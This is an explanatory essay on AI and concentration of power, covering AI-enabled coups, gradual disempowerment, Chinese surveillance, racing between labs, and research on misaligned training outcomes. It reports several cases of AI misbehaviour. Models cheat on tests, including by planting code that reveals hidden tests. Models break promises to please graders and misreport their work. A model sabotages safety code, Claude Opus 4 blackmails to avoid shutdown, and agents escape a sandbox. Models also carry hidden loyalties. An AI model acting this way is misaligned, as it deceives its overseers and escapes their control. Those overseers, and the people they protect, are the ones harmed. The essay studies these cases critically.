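Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They focus mainly on AI that surpasses human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and they describe three ways such a takeover could happen.

Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. American soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution and may refuse unlawful orders, such as an order to surround Congress, but what a drone does depends on whose commands its software accepts. A president might ask for military AI that takes orders directly from the president's office, arguing that emergencies require speed. People might see this change as a technical detail in a contract and recognize its importance only when the president refused to leave office.

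AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company, a few of its engineers or a foreign spy might train a model to serve them while it behaves normally in every test. An army that bought the model and connected it to its weapons might not discover the loyalty until the model had acted on it. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Human conspirators sometimes lose their nerve or confess, but copies of a model would all have the same hidden loyalty.

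Finally, a small group might have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Whoever ran a company's data centres could set millions of copies of it to work on finding weaknesses in military computers, designing weapons or planning how to divide the opposition. Rivals, courts and journalists would have nothing comparable to help them notice or respond. At first, the group would need only temporary exclusive access to models that followed instructions, not models with any special loyalty to it.

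Machines loyal to one person are a danger for later, when armies have automated much more. Armies in 2026 still consist mostly of people, and a country with a few thousand drones still needs soldiers to hold its cities. But AI could help coup plotters sooner, because they have rarely needed to defeat a whole army. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that coups succeed when the plotters convince everyone else in the military that they have already won. Realistic fake broadcasts and control of communications could help with that even if the plotters had few robots.

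A second objection is that other people will have AI too. An opposition party, a court or a rival company with similar models could uncover a plot and help people resist it. This is a good reply to the danger of exclusive access, and Davidson and colleagues propose something similar. They want developers to share their most capable systems with several independent groups, and governments to buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier. Wider access helps less against loyal weapons, because a court with excellent AI legal advice still couldn't make a drone obey its ruling.

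Developers could also train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic points out that such seizures have needed many people's cooperation, and asks Claude to refuse as one of those people might. AI refusals would then provide the check that human refusals once did. But the constitution covers Claude models for general use, and a government could order a special model that isn't trained to refuse. The developer can also change the training, and would presumably do that first if its leaders wanted to seize power.

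Letting a military AI system decide which orders are legitimate is also risky, because it might refuse a lawful one. Many safety researchers want AI to accept human control because its judgement may be bad. One compromise would be to have the system refuse only a short list of flagrant acts, such as firing on a parliament. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, though it is unclear how reliably anyone can find one that a skilled developer has tried to hide.

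Anyone planning such a coup would also have to trust the machines completely, since few human allies would be left to control them. If the models had aims of their own, the plotter might win power and then lose it to them. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but many plotters in history have been reckless.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anybody seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they have to keep people fairly healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting, and that its importance is hard to see because it has never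 been absent.

Suppose a government gets $90 of every $100 in revenue from people's work and $10 from AI companies, and harsh repression would cut what people produce by 30 per cent. Repression would then cost the government $27. If the shares were reversed, it would cost only $3. The government might not become any crueller, but it would have a much weaker financial reason to avoid repression.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with oil-dependent "rentier states", which don't need to tax their citizens much and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil does harm it, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no such general effect in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Norway was already a democracy when it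 found oil and has remained one. However, even the richest oil states still employ human soldiers and officials, so none shows what happens when a state can do without both.

People can hand control to AI without anyone intending harm, because each step looks sensible. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses customers to faster competitors. A ministry automates its offices to save money and answer letters the same day. A government that keeps people in command may fear falling behind its neighbours. This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its user asked, so better alignment of individual systems wouldn't be enough to stop it.

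Remedies in one area can also weaken people in another. If AI takes most jobs, the natural response is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. That would prevent poverty, but as Kulveit and colleagues point out, citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. The state could cut payments to people who caused trouble.

In the milder version of their forecast, Kulveit and colleagues describe people living comfortably but with little say. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which use modern tools to make more elaborate art than ever but have little influence over the countries around them. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and humans could eventually die out.

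The most natural objection is that people would notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such forecasts include only the processes that make matters worse, and describe a society that slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He expects strikes, new political movements, and countries that take different paths. People also react to what they expect to happen. For example, customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore thinks fear of advanced AI could cause great upheaval before the AI arrives.

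This is a serious weakness in the forecast, although Jedlička overstates it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, including taxes on AI, limits on what it may own and rules that require human oversight, and they expect competition between companies and countries to weaken these measures. They also argue that AI could help a state predict protests and stop them early. But they don't offer a way to tell how strong the resistance would be compared with these pressures, and nobody else has one either.

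The objection is strongest for the near future, because a general strike is a powerful threat only while the economy needs workers. People could probably stop the process if they objected early enough, but early on they would have little to object to, since they would be getting cheaper goods and faster public services.

Pensioners are another argument against the forecast, because they show that people can keep political power without being economically useful. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments treat them very well because they vote. But pensioners live in societies run by younger people, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody's work mattered, people would have only the vote to protect them.

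### Facial recognition and protest in China

Coups by AI and gradual disempowerment are both predictions. There is better evidence about facial recognition, a simpler technology that a government already uses to keep control. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether Chinese authorities buy it in response to unrest, and whether it works. They matched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with protests, public demands and threats recorded in news reports. ScienceBlog puts the number of these events at 9,267 between 2014 and 2020.

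When unrest in an area of China rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much something varies), the police there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Unrest may not have caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have more of both. To test this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm can affect whether a protest happens, but it has no obvious connection with police budgets. Police also bought more AI after unrest that the weather had helped bring about, and this estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

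Testing whether the technology reduces unrest is harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so places with more of it may have more protests even if it works. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest rose in areas with more and less police AI during weather that tends to encourage it. An extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, so weather that would normally have led to four additional protests would lead to about three. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras without AI had no detectable effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks. This makes it less likely that the places with more AI were simply better governed.

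The study is careful, but its evidence on whether AI suppresses unrest is weaker than its evidence on purchases. The main estimate meets the loosest of the usual standards for statistical significance and narrowly misses the next, though it meets that one too when the analysis accounts for differences in population. Some protests may also be missing from news reports because of censorship in China. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

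On the whole, the Communist Party has used AI for an old aim. It wanted to prevent unrest long before it had facial recognition, and the technology made it somewhat better at doing so. One result, however, points towards the loss of a check on its power. Police forces that bought more AI hired fewer officers the following year, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. These forces still employ a great many people, but hiring fewer for patrol leaves fewer officers who might sympathise with a crowd or refuse an order.

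### Chinese dominance and other dangers

In his essay for a16z, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI". He writes that China's leaders see AI as a means of controlling the population, "full stop", and intend to spread this use around the world through their networks, loans and apps. He concludes that the West should develop and deploy AI as fast as it can.

The Chinese study supports part of this. The police do buy AI for political control, and firms that won contracts after unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting. They also produced about ten more software products over two years, around half of them for commercial customers, so repression and ordinary business helped each other. But "full stop" is an exaggeration, since Chinese hospitals and banks buy AI too. Chinese companies have also released many of the best open-weight models, which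 give other people power that the Party can't easily take back. The trade records Beraja and colleagues used also include sales of surveillance technology by German and Israeli companies.

Andreessen's fear of China is also hard to reconcile with his argument from mass markets. If owners always gain by selling AI to everyone, and this empowers individuals, then Chinese citizens should become harder to control. If a government can instead use AI to dominate its people, then AI can concentrate power. He could answer that his argument requires a free market, and China isn't one. But governments maintain free markets, and a government or company with enough power could end one.

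Chinese dominance is a reason for fear because AI could give whoever controls it enormous power over everyone else, but the same reasoning applies to any country or company. Amodei, who is also worried about authoritarian governments, names AI companies as the next tier of risk. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he points out that they own huge data centres, understand the models best and talk to tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. He warns that they could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base", a warning that is more credible because his own company is one of them.

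Andreessen reasonably replies that the differences between governments matter. An American president faces elections, courts, a free press and state governments, and China's leader doesn't. It would probably be much worse for the Chinese Communist Party to have the only powerful AI than for several democracies to have it. Slowing AI development only in the West could make such a monopoly more likely.

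However, courts and elections work because people carry out the results. An official certifies the count, a marshal enforces the ruling, and a general ignores orders from a president who has lost an election. If AI takes over those jobs and obeys the president, a democracy has less protection than its constitution suggests. A rush to automate the army before China does would increase this danger at home. Rules about whose orders military AI accepts would reduce it without slowing AI research much, so someone who shares Andreessen's fear of China can support them.

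### The check that nobody designed

Much of this is AI amplifying existing ambitions. Politicians wanted to stay in office, companies wanted to dominate markets and police wanted to find protesters before AI could help them. A coup is clearly misuse, since somebody intends it. The amplification view explains why a person would attempt one, but not why ambitious people have so often failed, partly because they needed thousands of others who wanted something else. AI that made everyone equally more effective would leave that obstacle in place, but AI that replaced the people they needed would remove it.

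Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone seeking power. A finance minister who taxes AI profits, a general who buys drones and a manager who automates an office may all want their fellow citizens to stay in charge. If citizens lost power anyway, the loss would be structural, because none of these people intended it.

Constitutions give judges and legislatures explicit powers to restrain a ruler. A ruler is also restrained by needing clerks, soldiers and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. Constitutions contain little about this second restraint because nobody writing them could imagine a state without such people. No official therefore has the job of protecting it, and a government can gradually remove it without breaking a law by buying AI systems to do these people's work. To keep something like it, legislators would have to decide which jobs must stay with people who can refuse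 orders, or which orders an AI system must refuse in their place.

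## Harmful behaviour that no person asked for

An army of loyal machines would be dangerous because the machines would do as they were told. Andreessen is confident that AI will never do anything else. In his essay for a16z, he calls the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "profound category error". That means treating something as the wrong kind of thing altogether, like asking what the number seven weighs. AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone, he writes, "because it's not alive", and it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. His argument is easier to check one step at a time:

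- Only living things want anything.
- AI is not alive.
- Something that wants nothing cannot act against people.
- So AI cannot act against people.

Hardly anyone disputes the second step. The first and third steps are a problem because they use the word "want", which can mean two things.

Wanting can mean having a feeling, as when a thirsty person longs for water. Perhaps only living things have feelings, so the first step may be true in this sense. But then the third step is false, because something can cause harm without having feelings. Flu viruses make people ill, for example, though biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive.

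"Want" can also mean goal-directed behaviour, or adjusting actions until they lead to a particular result. One way to check for it is to block one route and see whether the system finds another. A toaster with a broken heating element stays cold. An agent booking a hotel room tries a second website when the first one crashes, and may telephone the hotel if that fails too. In this sense, the third step is plausible but the first is false, because software that nobody considers alive already behaves this way. Neither meaning makes both steps true, so the argument fails.

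A prompt only starts an agent's loop, which may then run for thousands of actions, including some the prompt didn't ask for. The honest firm that wanted its bills paid wrote a prompt that contained nothing about posing as a bank. Andreessen could answer that the agent is only doing what someone typed. Fortune (2023) summarised his view as that AI is just a "technical development" that responds to prompts, and in August 2025 he still argued that it is best understood as code (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*). Both descriptions are accurate, but they don't show that anyone asked for what the agent did.

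He has a better point about evolution. Animals fight for food and territory because ancestors that did so left more offspring. AI has no such ancestors, which is a good reason not to assume that it will fear death or enjoy dominating others. But training is also a kind of selection, since it keeps whatever behaviour scores well. An AI system's aims therefore depend on what developers score and what else happens to earn a high score.

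Dwarkesh Patel's *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* responds to Andreessen's claim that people build, own and control AI. Patel answers that the people who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down. People can own a machine completely and still get a result none of them wants, and Patel is worried about machines that may become more powerful than any human.

Chernobyl is a good reply to the claim about control but a weaker one to the claim about goals. Andreessen could class it as human error, because a reactor has no aims and the operators made terrible mistakes. A reactor also doesn't look for ways around the safeguards people add. To show that AI is different, Patel's side needs evidence that training produces systems that pursue results nobody chose.

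Andreessen complains that people who fear extinction from AI offer no testable hypothesis and never explain what would prove them wrong. That was a fair complaint, and predictions of extinction are still hard to test. But researchers can test the smaller claim that training can make a model do harmful things that neither its developer nor its user requested.

### How training can produce unwanted aims

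Developers usually can't score exactly what they want, so they score something close to it. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. As Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, the system found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but the system still scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

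Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Language models do it most visibly in programming, where developers often reward code that passes automatic tests. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a very hard problem. It solves the problem in 10 of them, writes code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers in 50, and fails in the other 940. Both the 10 solutions and the 50 cheats pass the tests, so five-sixths of the attempts that training reinforces are cheats. On an easy problem, real solutions would far outnumber cheats, so this danger grows as developers set harder tasks.

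Cheating has not disappeared as models have improved. According to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without representing the grader at all. Other cheating is more elaborate. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model planted code in its early submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested in the same setup. (Agents can also pick up cheating from one another, which is a separate problem.)

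Training can go wrong even when the score measures what the developers want. In another video game, researchers rewarded an AI system for collecting a coin, which was what they wanted it to do. But the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the system learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the system often ran past it. Similarly, a program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others. In both cases, the wrong lesson earned the same score as the right one during training, so the developers could not have detected the problem from the scores.

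These systems had learned habits rather than large-scale goals, and some people think the same will be true of much more capable AI. On this view, a trained model is a collection of competing rules of thumb that different situations trigger, with no single goal that would make taking over the world worthwhile. This argument is a much better reason for calm than comparing AI to a toaster.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a system can lack a single consistent goal and still respond to what is useful. Many people, similarly, have no overall plan for their lives but would take more power if they could do so safely. Planning helps with so many tasks that training will probably produce it, and a system that plans can work out that money or influence would help. Even a system that couldn't plan might have harmful habits, because training keeps habits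 that work.

Their reply shows that a bundle of habits isn't automatically safe, but it doesn't show that such a system is likely to seek power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the argument for an AI takeover credible but not established, and think establishing it would take extensive evidence. The evidence so far concerns less dramatic behaviour.

### Emergent misalignment

For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

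The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the team selected, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. None of the 6,000 training exchanges was about enslaving people or taking pills. The rate was about 6 per cent on a broader set of questions fixed in advance, so the model was usually still polite and helpful.

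The team also trained two models for comparison. One was trained on secure code and stayed well behaved, so the extra training alone didn't cause the change. The other was trained on the same flawed code as the original model, but with requests in which the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. It stayed well behaved too. Only the model that learned to give flawed code to users without telling them became hostile in general. The most likely explanation is that its training strengthened a general pattern, something like the character of an assistant that secretly harms people, which then showed up in other kinds of conversation.

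Betley and colleagues trained the model to write bad code, not to give advice about sleeping pills, and they found the wider effect by accident while studying something else. This weakens the objection that they trained the model to do something bad and got something bad. A more serious limitation is that no sensible company trains a model to sabotage its customers' software.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an experiment closer to ordinary practice. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also got worse in other settings. When they asked it to work on the code of a safety project, for example, it tried to sabotage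 the code 12 per cent of the time.

They also found a simple remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This matches the result with the security class, where the act also stayed the same and only its apparent meaning changed. Højmark and colleagues' full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes the remedy as partial, because models trained this way can still pick up bad habits. It also requires the developer to know beforehand that cheating is likely.

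### Models that side with the grader

A well-behaved model may be trying to do what its developers want, or it may be trying to get a high score from the grader, the automatic process that evaluates its work. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for hidden misbehaviour, worked with OpenAI on a way to tell them apart and published the results in July 2026.

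Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a world where graders reward one way of writing code and users prefer another. For the other copy they swapped the preferences. If *f* is one of the two styles, their measure is

*grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the other party prefers it*

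A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points. A negative gap would mean that the model sided with the users.

The documents described only what people and graders prefer, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no misbehaving model to imitate. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on three models they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

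They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training, all before any safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions tended to side with the grader more than the earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leaders, the gap changed much less. Training had apparently made the model more attentive to graders, but not to authority in general.

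Another test concerned honesty, which matters more than programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. In one set of documents, graders rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. In the other set, graders rewarded honesty and the leaders valued finished tasks. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

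| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finished tasks | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version broke its promise nearly as often before it had seen any of the documents. Documents describing graders who reward finished tasks therefore made little difference, presumably because the model already behaved as if graders did so. The model kept its promise 91 per cent of the time after seeing documents describing graders who reward honesty, which was a very large change. This is only partly reassuring, because its honesty then depends on somebody checking, and people most want honest assistants when nobody can check.

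The o3 that customers used had safety training, so these figures don't describe it. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and all of them involved programming or similar work. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that the two sets of documents differed in some way that favoured the grader. Still, the experiment separates two explanations that usually look identical, and it found the difference in a model produced by a leading company's ordinary training. OpenAI's developers rewarded success at tasks, without asking for a model that would break a promise to satisfy scoring software.

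### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reports two problems described by Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It was worse than its predecessor in both respects, although it was better at finishing difficult tasks without help.

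Those two changes may be connected. If training rewards finished tasks, a model may learn that it scores better by not stopping to ask permission and by reporting success rather than admitting failure. That would fit the grader study, but it is a guess about this particular model. Jain's comparison with the predecessor also doesn't show how often either model misbehaved.

The case is still valuable because OpenAI reported it despite having a commercial interest in its new model passing. Researchers who study AI risk, by contrast, have an interest in finding alarming behaviour. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the company had already described Astra as "state-of-the-art" in several kinds of work. It evidently didn't intend the behaviour that stopped the launch.

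The case also gives optimists some support, because OpenAI found the problem and kept the model off the market, as one would hope if people control AI. But OpenAI did so by testing its own product before release. The safeguard Andreessen emphasises, policing people who misuse AI, would not have helped because no user had asked for the harmful behaviour.

### Whether the tests are too contrived

Many of the most alarming results come from scenarios that researchers wrote. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave each model control of a fictional company's e-mail. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers deliberately left the model few ways to prevent the shutdown other than blackmail, which Claude Opus 4 tried in 96 per cent of runs.

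Real offices seldom combine a threat, a secret and a deadline the way these test scenarios do. If researchers rewrite a scenario until a model misbehaves, the result reflects their persistence as much as the model's tendencies. Anthropic warns about this in its own work, which deliberately searches for failures and often includes details tailored to the models being tested, so it advises caution about the rates of misbehaviour it reports. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and act out the role the scenario suggests.

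This objection is strong against treating 96 per cent as a forecast, but weaker against the claim that models can behave this way at all. Engineers crash cars into concrete walls to learn what happens in a crash, not how often drivers hit walls. Lynch and colleagues also looked at whether the model behaved this way because it thought it was being tested. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The researchers didn't control which conclusion it reached, so the conclusion may not have caused the difference. But if the model used blackmail only because it thought it was being tested, we would expect the opposite pattern.

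The objection also doesn't fit all the evidence. The AI steering the boat in CoastRunners was playing an ordinary game, and the problems with Astra concerned permission and honest reporting, which come up in almost any office job. Rare failures can also matter if people use a model enough. Suppose agents carry out 100 million tasks a day and do something seriously harmful in one out of every 100,000. A tester who watched 1,000 tasks would have about a 99 per cent chance of seeing no such incident, while the public would face 1,000 of them a day.

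### Whether models only imitate stories

Language models learn from text that includes a century of stories about machines that turn on their makers, as well as essays by people who worry about AI. A model that talks about enslaving humanity may just be continuing a familiar story, and Betley's retrained model did often sound like a film villain. Panda and Reddie explain the models' nuclear threats in a similar way. If this explanation is right, the models have no harmful aims of their own, and the statements that frighten people are imitations of human fiction.

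Imitation probably explains much of this behaviour. It fits Amodei's view that pre-training leaves a model with many possible characters, and it would explain why training on bad code made a model act like a villain rather than just a bad programmer. It also suggests remedies, such as changing the material about AI in models' training data.

But imitated behaviour can still do harm. If an agent with access to a company's bank account imitates a story about an embezzler, the company still loses money. The harm also doesn't trace back to anyone's intention in the way the amplification view requires. A novelist who wrote about a murderous computer in 1968 wasn't asking for someone to build one, and a firm that buys an agent to pay its invoices isn't asking for a harmful machine either.

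Some of the behaviour can't be imitation, because the system that played CoastRunners learned from the game and was never trained on text. The o3 versions were trained on plenty of text, but a story about rebellious machines doesn't explain why a model would switch to a different style of code when the grading criteria changed.

### Responsibility and intention

The last objection, which comes closest to saving the amplification view, is that every failure leads back to a human decision. Developers choose the training texts, the tasks and the scores, and they decide when to release a model. OpenAI's engineers chose to reward points instead of finished races, and Betley and colleagues chose the flawed code. On this account, the harm is ordinary human error that a powerful machine has amplified. Defenders of this view add that talk of AI with its own aims lets companies avoid responsibility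 by blaming the product.

The facts in this objection are right, and the worry about excuses is justified. An accident can still be the maker's fault, as with the Boeing crashes, especially if the maker had warning. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes hidden misalignment as an expected result of training models to trade off competing objectives, so a company that ignored the danger now could hardly claim to be surprised by it.

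But someone can be responsible for a harm without intending it. The German company that sold thalidomide as a sedative was responsible for thousands of birth defects that it did not intend. A law against deliberately poisoning babies would not have prevented them, but compulsory testing might have, which is why many countries tightened their drug rules afterwards.

"Human error amplified" also leaves out the agent's own part in the harm. If an engineer miscalculates the load on a bridge and it collapses, the collapse is that error on a larger scale. Strengthening the weak beam would not make the bridge fail in some other way. But suppose a developer mistakenly rewards an accounting agent for balanced books without checking whether the entries are true. The agent may invent a supplier, and if an auditor starts checking suppliers, it may find another way to make the books balance. These steps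 come from the agent's search for a high score and were not part of the developer's error.

People intended to build these systems but did not intend the harm, so the origin claim holds only in its weak reading. The objection also does little to support Andreessen's position on policy, because if these failures are developers' errors, that is a reason to put duties on developers.

### When obedience helps the wrong person

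Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that trying to prevent such behaviour by making AI follow people's wishes more faithfully can make misuse easier. They have in mind future systems that surpass people at all intellectual work, though they think a milder form of the trade-off may exist already. People might lose control of such a system if it doesn't do what its operators want, but a system that does would give the operators enormous power, and some of them may have terrible aims. A badly aligned system would at least be useless to a would-be dictator, who needs AI that follows orders reliably.

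Suppose an ordinary agent is given a task with 20 steps and must do what its user wants at every one. If it does so 90 per cent of the time at each step, it finishes the whole task about 12 per cent of the time. If better training raises the figure to 99 per cent, it finishes about 82 per cent of the time. That makes success almost seven times as likely, whether the user is an honest accountant or a fraudster. The same improvement would have helped the Chinese hackers whose agent sometimes gave them passwords that didn't work.

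The trade-off isn't inevitable, because a model can be aligned with its developer as well as its users. A developer can train it to help users with nearly everything but to refuse a fraudster, which makes it less faithful to that user and more faithful to the developer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that some approaches to alignment need not increase misuse, and that the size of the trade-off depends on the technique and the setting. But they conclude that many current techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. They recommend making safeguards harder to break, limiting what AI systems can do without supervision and, above all, better governance.

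Andreessen offers human control of AI as a reason not to worry, but his own fear of China implies that this control is reassuring only if the people who have it can be trusted. People who fear misalignment also face a difficulty, because preventing it would remove an obstacle that may now be hindering some criminals and dictators.

Patel's essay shows how easily the two dangers are confused. He suggests that much of the harm from China developing advanced AI first would come from its neglect of alignment. But a government that wants to control its people has an unusually strong motive to make AI obey, and an obedient system might strengthen that control. Both fears are reasonable, but the first is a reason to help Chinese developers with alignment, while the second is a reason to hesitate before doing so.

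Some kinds of safety research avoid this conflict better than others. A method for detecting whether a model reports its actions honestly helps a hospital more than a fraudster, because the fraudster mostly cares about getting the money. A method for making a model carry out any order helps both equally. Training a model to refuse certain orders protects the public from people who use the model, but not from whoever controls its training.

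## Harm from competition and from AI systems interacting

Some dangers would remain even if every AI system did what its user wanted and refused to help criminals, because users and developers respond to one another. These risks are structural, meaning that each person or company can take a sensible step, given what the others are doing, and together they can still reach a result that none of them would have chosen.

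### Why two careful companies might hurry

Suppose two AI developers share a market worth $20 billion. Each has a new model and can release it now or test it for another six months. If both make the same choice, each earns $10 billion. If only one releases now, it earns $16 billion and the other earns $4 billion.

But each hurried release adds a 10 per cent chance of an accident that turns the public against AI and costs each company $40 billion. This lowers each company's expected earnings by $4 billion, whichever of them hurried. The table gives their expected earnings in billions of dollars.

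| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 12 |
| A hurries | A 12, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

If B waits, A earns 12 by hurrying and 10 by waiting. If B hurries, A earns 2 by hurrying and nothing by waiting. A therefore hurries whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each earns 2, although both would have preferred to wait and earn 10 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Appealing to the companies' good intentions wouldn't help, because both already want the better result and neither can get it alone.

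The dilemma depends on how likely the companies think an accident is. A company that put the chance at 20 per cent would wait whatever its rival did, because the expected cost of hurrying ($8 billion) would exceed the $6 billion gain. If the chance were only 1 per cent, both would hurry and still earn $9.2 billion each, so the race would do them little harm. Companies may also disagree about the danger, and then the less worried one hurries. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about dangerous research, where the least cautious group can decide the outcome for everyone.

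A government could change the result by fining anyone who releases an untested model $3 billion. A company that hurried alone would earn $9 billion instead of $12 billion, and if both hurried, each would lose $1 billion. Both companies would therefore wait and earn $10 billion each, and neither would pay the fine. So a company can have an honest reason to ask for a rule that restricts it.

### The race in 2026

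In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies warned in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They added that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not yet ask anyone to do so.

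OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. According to a count he quotes, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff. Soares thought the wording far too mild, arguing that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed as widely about whether it would collapse as they do about AI. IFP, an American policy institute, agrees that some preparation is justified but objects that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many policies.

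Companies do sometimes pause training even when their competitors don't. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies to get a higher score on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the incident led OpenAI to pause its training, though only temporarily. That fits the calculation above, since a company that has just had such an incident will estimate a higher chance of an accident.

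One Saturday in September, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At the end of that month, they signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. No new law had followed by early December (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require developers to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and let outside evaluators into their offices. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead.

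Anthropic has voluntarily adopted such a wait, but only for 14 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). It has also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. We would expect this difference from the payoff table, because a company risks less by being cautious when its rivals have to be equally cautious. A less charitable reading is that Anthropic gives up very little by waiting 14 days.

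Amodei argues that competition can also reward caution, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. If caution attracts enough talent and customers, companies gain less by hurrying. The evidence for this is mostly his own account. He also admits that his company has the most influence over others when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

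### Whom the rules would serve

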